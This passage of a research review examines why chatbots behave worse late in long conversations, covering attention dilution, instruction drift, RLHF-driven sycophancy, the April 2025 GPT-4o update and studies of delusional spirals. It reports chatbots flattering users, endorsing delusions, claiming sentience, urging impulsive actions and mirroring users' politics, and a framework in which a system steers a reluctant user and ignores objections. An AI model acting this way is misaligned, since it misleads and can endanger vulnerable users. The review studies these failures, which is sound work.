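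Another set of earlier turns was meant to lead the model to the wrong answer. With these, Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate as the conversation grew and said "I don't know" less often. The other two models did not become less accurate. The content of the turns therefore changed the effect of length, but not in the same way for every model.

### Why length might matter

One proposed explanation is that attention spreads over more text. Before a model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every token in the context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A token's weight is the exponential of its relevance score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores.

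Suppose a safety rule in the opening instructions is a single token whose attention score has an exponential of 10,000, while the exponential for each filler token is 1. The rule gets 91% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens and only 9% among 100,000. In the 1,000-token case, adding one other token that scores as highly as the rule cuts the rule's share to about 48%. A lot of irrelevant text can therefore have little effect if the model scores it low enough, while a few relevant passages can greatly reduce the rule's share.

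Liu's measurements fit this account. Across more than 126,000 trials, the attention remaining on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly each model did, while length explained only 2% to 8%. But Liu did not test whether changing the attention changes performance, so attention is a good predictor but not yet a demonstrated cause. If a safety rule competes in the same way with earlier replies that broke it, this competition could also be part of how demonstrations work.

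The second explanation is attention decay, in which the model's attention to its opening instructions fades. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, after observing drift in conversations between two copies of LLaMA-2-70B. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be very happy, and a test question at each round checked whether a copy still followed it. Over 200 conversations, the model stopped following its own instruction and gradually adopted its partner's. Length might explain why it stopped following its own instruction, but not why it adopted its partner's, which looks more like imitation.

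The researchers then measured attention in one part of a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share of attention going to the opening instruction dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply. If every new token diluted attention equally, the share would also have declined during the reply, so the drop seems to depend on new messages from the other speaker and not just on the total amount of text. The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which the chatbot's own text stays close to the directions already present in its internal activity, while the other speaker's text adds new ones.

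Li and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the instruction by raising the instruction's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instruction more reliably but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. This shows that attention to an instruction affects how well a model follows it, but not that falling attention caused the original drift. Extra attention might help whatever the cause, and the researchers say their measurements show only that the drift and the fall in attention occur together.

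Later work has mostly confirmed the drift but hasn't isolated its mechanism. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Robinette et al. (2026) found that models with several architectures followed instructions less well as conversations grew. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that characters fade is consistent with this. But fading can't directly explain the loss of a refusal learned in training, because the refusal comes from the weights and not from a passage in the context that the model could attend to less.

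For trained behaviour, a more natural explanation is too little training on long conversations. The training data may contain thousands of examples of refusing in the first turn and hardly any at turn 100. Li and colleagues blame a mismatch between training on single exchanges and use in open-ended dialogue, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that very long tasks are unlike the short sequences used in training. Neither group trained a model to test this. The comparison of Llama before and after instruction training shows that training can change how a model responds to a long context, but instruction training changes much more than the length of the examples.

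A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same refusals. In one copy's training data, the refusals would appear only at the start of a chat. In the other's, they would appear at many points in long, harmless conversations. If filler then weakened refusals in the first copy but not in the second, a shortage of long conversations in training would be a likely cause of the weakening.

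## Whether in-context learning alone can explain late-session failures

Length can change a model's behaviour even when the context contains no bad examples, so learning from examples is not the only possible cause of a late-session failure. How much it explains depends on which of three claims someone is making:

- In-context learning is necessary, so no late-session failure happens without it.
- It is sufficient, so the exchanges in an ordinary chat are enough to cause the failure, whatever the model's training and whatever the user does.
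- It is one part of the cause, and other things contribute too.

If in-context learning means any effect of the context, the first claim is true almost by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The claims are worth testing only if the term means something narrower, that the model learns a behavior from examples of an assistant behaving that way.

The claim that in-context learning is necessary for late-session failures is already doubtful, since random padding changed some models' refusal rates. The claim that it is sufficient doesn't explain where the examples come from when no attacker writes them. Learning from examples might explain how three bad replies became thirty, but something else has to explain the first three. Chance could produce them in a few conversations, but it would not make long chats worse on average if the model behaved like an ideal Bayesian predictor.

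### The rival explanations

One rival explanation is a trained tendency to agree with the user. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed a set of these judgements from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises how training could amplify this preference. If agreeable replies already tend to get high scores, the system that predicts the scores learns to reward agreement itself, and the chat model then learns to agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm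 or both were responsible.

A tendency to agree with the user could be present from the first message but show only later. Someone who opens a chat by asking whether a mole looks dangerous has given the model nothing to agree with. Three hours later, they may have said they are certain it is cancer and that their doctor never listens. The model may then agree more often because the context contains more opinions to agree with, even if its own earlier replies had no effect on its behavior.

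The user may also start asking for different things. If the model would answer the new request just as badly in a new chat, the bad answer is not a late-session failure as defined here, although it looks like one in a transcript. Finally, a memory feature may carry history from earlier chats into even the first turn of a new one.

| Explanation | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|
| Learning from examples | Replacing the earlier bad replies with good ones prevents the failure |
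| A trained tendency to agree | Removing the user's opinions prevents it, but replacing the replies does not |
| A change in the user | The late request gets the same bad reply in a new chat |
| A memory feature | The failure appears early in a new chat and disappears when memory is off |

These tests are harder to interpret when several causes act together. If a model has agreed with the user for an hour, deleting the user's opinions also makes the model's earlier replies hard to understand, because the transcript no longer shows what it was agreeing with.

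### Two weeks of real conversation

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask one. The website kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 messages and built up 34,416 tokens of context.

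The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user was at fault in any way. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

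The models answered with no context and with three kinds of context:

- A student's real chats from the two weeks.
- A memory profile, which a model had distilled from those chats. An instruction to personalise the reply came with it.
- Synthetic chats of the same length, made by joining short ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks. These contained nothing about the student.

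The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, then the rise in percentage points with each kind of context. A dash means the paper reports no significant rise.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Real chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
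| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | – |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. The exact size of each rise is uncertain because it comes from a regression with separate terms for gender and politics. Strictly, each estimate describes participants who were neither men nor liberal, and there were only eight of those. The researchers found no significant differences between groups, but with 38 people they could easily have missed some.

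The memory results are hard to explain as learning from examples. A profile describes the user without reproducing the old exchanges, so it gives the model no assistant replies to imitate. Yet it produced the largest rises in sycophancy in three of the five models. Jain and colleagues did not test the instruction to personalise without a profile, so some of the effect may come from the instruction, but neither the instruction nor the profile is a demonstration. Sycophancy can therefore increase with context that contains no examples of it, which counts against the claim that examples are necessary.

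The real chats contained replies from GPT 4.1 Mini, the most sycophantic of the five models without context, yet they raised sycophancy by only 2 to 12 points in three models. Synthetic chats of the same length had a similar effect in two of those three, so most of the rise in those two did not depend on what the student or the chatbot had said. The synthetic chats still showed an assistant giving people what they asked for, and a model might learn a general habit of pleasing the user from that. The results can't distinguish such a habit from an effect of length.

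Llama 4 Scout provides the best evidence of learning from the real conversations, which raised its rate by 10 points more than the synthetic ones did. However, the model produced gibberish with 38% of the real contexts and 55% of the synthetic ones. The researchers excluded these, so the comparison covers only the contexts that didn't produce gibberish.

The experiment was also a demanding test of the hypothesis, because most of the students' chats were about practical matters such as coursework, data analysis and recipes, and may have given the models few occasions to tell someone they were in the right. An evening's conversation about a quarrel with a sister would give them many more. The small rises show that two weeks of ordinary use did not teach most of these models to flatter, but a more personal conversation might.

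### Mirroring a user's politics

Jain and colleagues also tested whether context made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini reflect a user's political views. They asked each model to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how similar each explanation was to their own views, without knowing which explanations came from a model that had their chats in context.

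Adding the chats made no significant difference on average. The effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Each model wrote a paragraph guessing at them, and the student rated its accuracy. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. When the guess was very accurate, the model's explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model had declined to guess.

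This looks more like inference about the user than imitation of earlier replies. If someone mentions that they volunteer for a climate campaign, the model can infer their politics from that one remark, even if it has never answered a political question for them. A trained tendency to please can then lead it to use that inference. But students whose politics were easy to guess may also have discussed politics more, giving the model more political replies to copy. The study did not vary how much the chats revealed, so it cannot rule this out.

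### An update that changed the model and not the chats

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

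People presumably did not start writing very different messages that week, but the model's replies changed noticeably. This is good evidence that training can make a model much more sycophantic even when the contexts stay roughly the same. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Early tests with a small number of users did not expose the problem, because those users seemed to like the new model.

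The case is an imperfect comparison because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. The first repair also changed the context. Late on 27 April, before restoring the old model, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. Although the fault came mainly from training, OpenAI reports that this edit of a few lines reduced much of the harm.

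OpenAI did not report how GPT-4o's flattery varied with the length of a chat. If the model already flattered users in its first reply, the failure was general rather than specific to late in a session. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That might mean the flattery got worse as people kept talking, or only that ratings of single replies failed to capture what users would want in the long run. OpenAI could settle the question by giving old and new versions of the model the same long transcripts, cut off at different turns.

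### A spiral without any learning by the chatbot

A conversation can also get steadily worse while the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives but does not at first suspect that the chatbot may be trying to please her.

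The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts with a belief of 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random according to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with a probability of 60%.
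3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π (pi) it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it honestly.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if the chatbot were always honest.

Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so she becomes 99% certain of the falsehood once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve. With an honest chatbot, this has less than a 1% chance of ever happening. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Even at a π of 0.1, significantly more users reached 99% certainty than with an honest chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users did.

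The number π stays the same throughout each conversation, and the chatbot learns nothing from its earlier replies. Its reports can still become misleading more often as the user's opinions change. Suppose π is 0.8. In the first round, the chatbot's report is misleading 48% of the time. Once the user is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, she says so nearly every time, and the reports are then misleading 88% of the time. Scoring the transcript would show a steep decline and make it look as if the chatbot had learned from its earlier replies, but it was reacting to her latest message and would have given the same answers to the same opinions in a new chat.

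Two possible remedies helped in the simulation but did not eliminate the problem. A chatbot that reported only true evidence could still mislead users by choosing which evidence to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, and did best when it was extremely sycophantic, because they could notice it more easily. When it was moderately sycophantic, they were still at more risk than with an honest chatbot.

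A simulation can show that a fixed tendency to agree is enough to cause a spiral, but not that real spirals happen this way. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models, so the tendency is realistic. However, the assumption that real chatbots do not learn from their own replies is unrealistic, given the evidence on self-conditioning. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation weakened substantially when the AI's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusion-related language. This result is consistent with a loop between user and chatbot, but also with learning from examples, because more careful replies leave better examples in the context.

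### What the logs of delusional chats can separate

The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* fit all of these explanations. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages by one of the paper's figures and more than 80% by another. In 37.5% of messages, they told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. This sycophancy could have come from a trained tendency, and it also gave the chatbots many examples to learn from in context.

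Many of the harmful replies closely followed something the user had said. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but also that people who were already attached may have both invited affection and stayed longer.

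*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same project to estimate who was influencing whom. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades by a constant proportion with every turn. The paper estimated four paths of influence.

| Influence | Initial strength (log odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average over the logs (log odds) |
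|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone after two turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker effect at first, but it lasted longer. Because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, this influence built up, and on average it was more than four times the user's influence on the chatbot.

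This is some of the best evidence from real conversations that a model's earlier replies sustain its bad behaviour. It is also hard to explain with a chatbot like the one Chandra and colleagues simulated. Once the user's latest message was known, the chatbot's earlier replies still helped predict its next reply in the logs, but not in the simulation.

However, the estimated influence soon levels off. With a half-life of 2.5 turns, an unbroken run of delusional replies reaches 75% of its eventual effect after five replies and about 94% after ten. That could keep a chatbot in a spiral it had already entered, but it would not make turn 300 worse than turn 30. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the influence keeps growing with every example. Mehta and colleagues' model assumes that influence fades at a constant rate, so the early limit partly results from that choice. Fitting a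 version with slower, power-law fading to the same logs would show which version describes them better.

The chatbot's apparent influence on itself could also have other causes. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If someone discusses a spiritual awakening in one chat and a tax return in another, delusional replies will cluster in the first, and the chatbot will seem to influence itself. The labels could also contribute, because a language model labelled each message after reading the three before it, so a delusional reply could have affected the next reply's label. About a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional were not, according to most human raters. If the labels missed part of what users were saying, the chatbot's earlier replies could have stood in for it in the statistical model.

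Logs also omit some of the text that the model received. One participant had the chatbot write a message describing the personality they wanted it to keep, then pasted it into many new conversations. That message appears in the transcript, but text added by a company's memory feature may not. The model's weights may also have changed, because a log covering several months can span an update like the one in April 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the model that nine of the 19 participants had used. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited more than 1,000 conversation turns and found differences between the chat application and the programming interface, and between tests of nominally the same model at different times.

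*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis, and Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run an experiment that might provoke delusions in people. It is easier to study why a chatbot endorses a delusion, because researchers can edit an old transcript and give it to a model without involving a vulnerable person. Better statistics alone would not answer this question, because in a real log the user's state, the chatbot's earlier replies and the subject of the chat nearly always change together.

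### The alignment-drift framework

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) treats all of this as one process. It defines alignment drift as a gradual change in which a system's replies depend less on the user's current message and more on the history of the interaction, while still seeming helpful.

Yao separates the literal meaning of a message, called signal A, from what the system infers from the context, called signal B. In the paper's main example, an exhausted user says they do not want to finish a report for their manager, which is a refusal (signal A). The chatbot remembers that the user is afraid of losing their job, so it infers that they want an easier way to finish (signal B) and keeps offering one until they give in. Each inference affects the reply, which stays in the context and influences the next inference. Users also approve of replies that make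 them feel understood, which strengthens the strategy of acting on these inferences.

The process has three stages. At first, the user corrects the system often and reveals little. Later, the replies fit so well that corrections become rare. In the last, critical stage, corrections stop working because the system interprets even objections according to its old strategy. Yao claims that drift can slow but reverses only if the user ends or clears the conversation.

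Yao gives no data for the framework, and some of its claims conflict with experiments. Without a reset, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range after a series of ordinary questions, and Llama 3.1 8B drifted towards a value for a few turns and then turned back. Those conversations were much shorter than the ones Yao has in mind, but they show that drift can reverse. Yao also says that the system selects replies to keep the user talking. Training that rewards engagement could produce such behaviour, but the paper gives no evidence that it has.

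Yao uses Chandra and colleagues' simulation to argue that drift happens even with a perfectly rational user, but in that simulation only the user's belief changes. The chatbot does not drift in Yao's sense, because its replies depend only on the user's latest opinion and new evidence, not on the conversation history.

The framework is still useful for predicting how models respond to corrections. A model that is merely agreeable should accept an objection at least as readily at turn 200 as at turn 2, whereas one that has learned a strategy from its own replies should resist the later objection. Researchers could test this by inserting the same objection at different points in real transcripts and measuring how often the model changes course. If it did so less often later on, that would be evidence against a simple tendency to agree.

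### Starting odds and what moves them

Training and context can both contribute to late-session failures. Training sets the odds of bad behaviour at the start of a chat, and the context then changes them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a carefully trained model starts with log odds of −6 for a harmful reply. Training that rewards agreement adds 3, and an evening of chat filled with bad examples also adds 3.

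| | No bad examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Careful training | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| Training that rewards agreement | 4.7% | 50% |

Training or context alone occasionally causes a failure, but together they cause a failure half the time. Removing either would prevent about nine in ten of the failures that occur when both are present, so those failures can't be divided into a percentage caused by training and a percentage caused by context. This interaction also explains how an update like the one to GPT-4o could make existing chats more dangerous even if nobody added anything to them.

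The reply is probably right, but it seems to oversimplify what training does. Anil and colleagues found that safety training changed the intercept but not the exponent, which would mean that it affects only the starting odds. But in Jain and colleagues' study, the same students' chats affected models very differently. In log odds, the rates rose by about 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for Llama 4 Scout. Claude and Gemini started from similar rates, so their starting odds don't explain the difference between them. GPT 5.1 started at 41%, which left plenty of room to rise, but its rate did not change significantly.

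Other work also suggests that a given context affects some models more than others. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes four patterns in models' behaviour as delusions escalated, and reports that an earlier study by Nicholls and colleagues found differences between five models as context accumulated. Training therefore seems to affect how much the context changes a model's behaviour, as well as how the model behaves at the start. Nobody has identified which part of the training is responsible.

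It is also unclear which kind of context causes these failures. A bad example, a user's opinion, a memory profile and the length of the context can all change the odds of one. Attributing failures to "context" in general relies on the broad sense of in-context learning, which is unfalsifiable and doesn't help a developer identify what to fix. Replacing old replies with a summary might help if those replies are the problem, but it could make things worse if the cause is a profile of the user.

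The reply also doesn't explain why the odds should shift towards failure more often than away from it, since good responses stay in the context too. Some further imbalance is needed to explain the decline that OpenAI described in long conversations. Safety training may have made good examples influence the model less than bad ones, or users may grow more insistent as a conversation continues and give an agreeable model worse things to agree with. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the model's responses and the user's messages separately in the same long conversations, and repeat this with models that differ only in their training.
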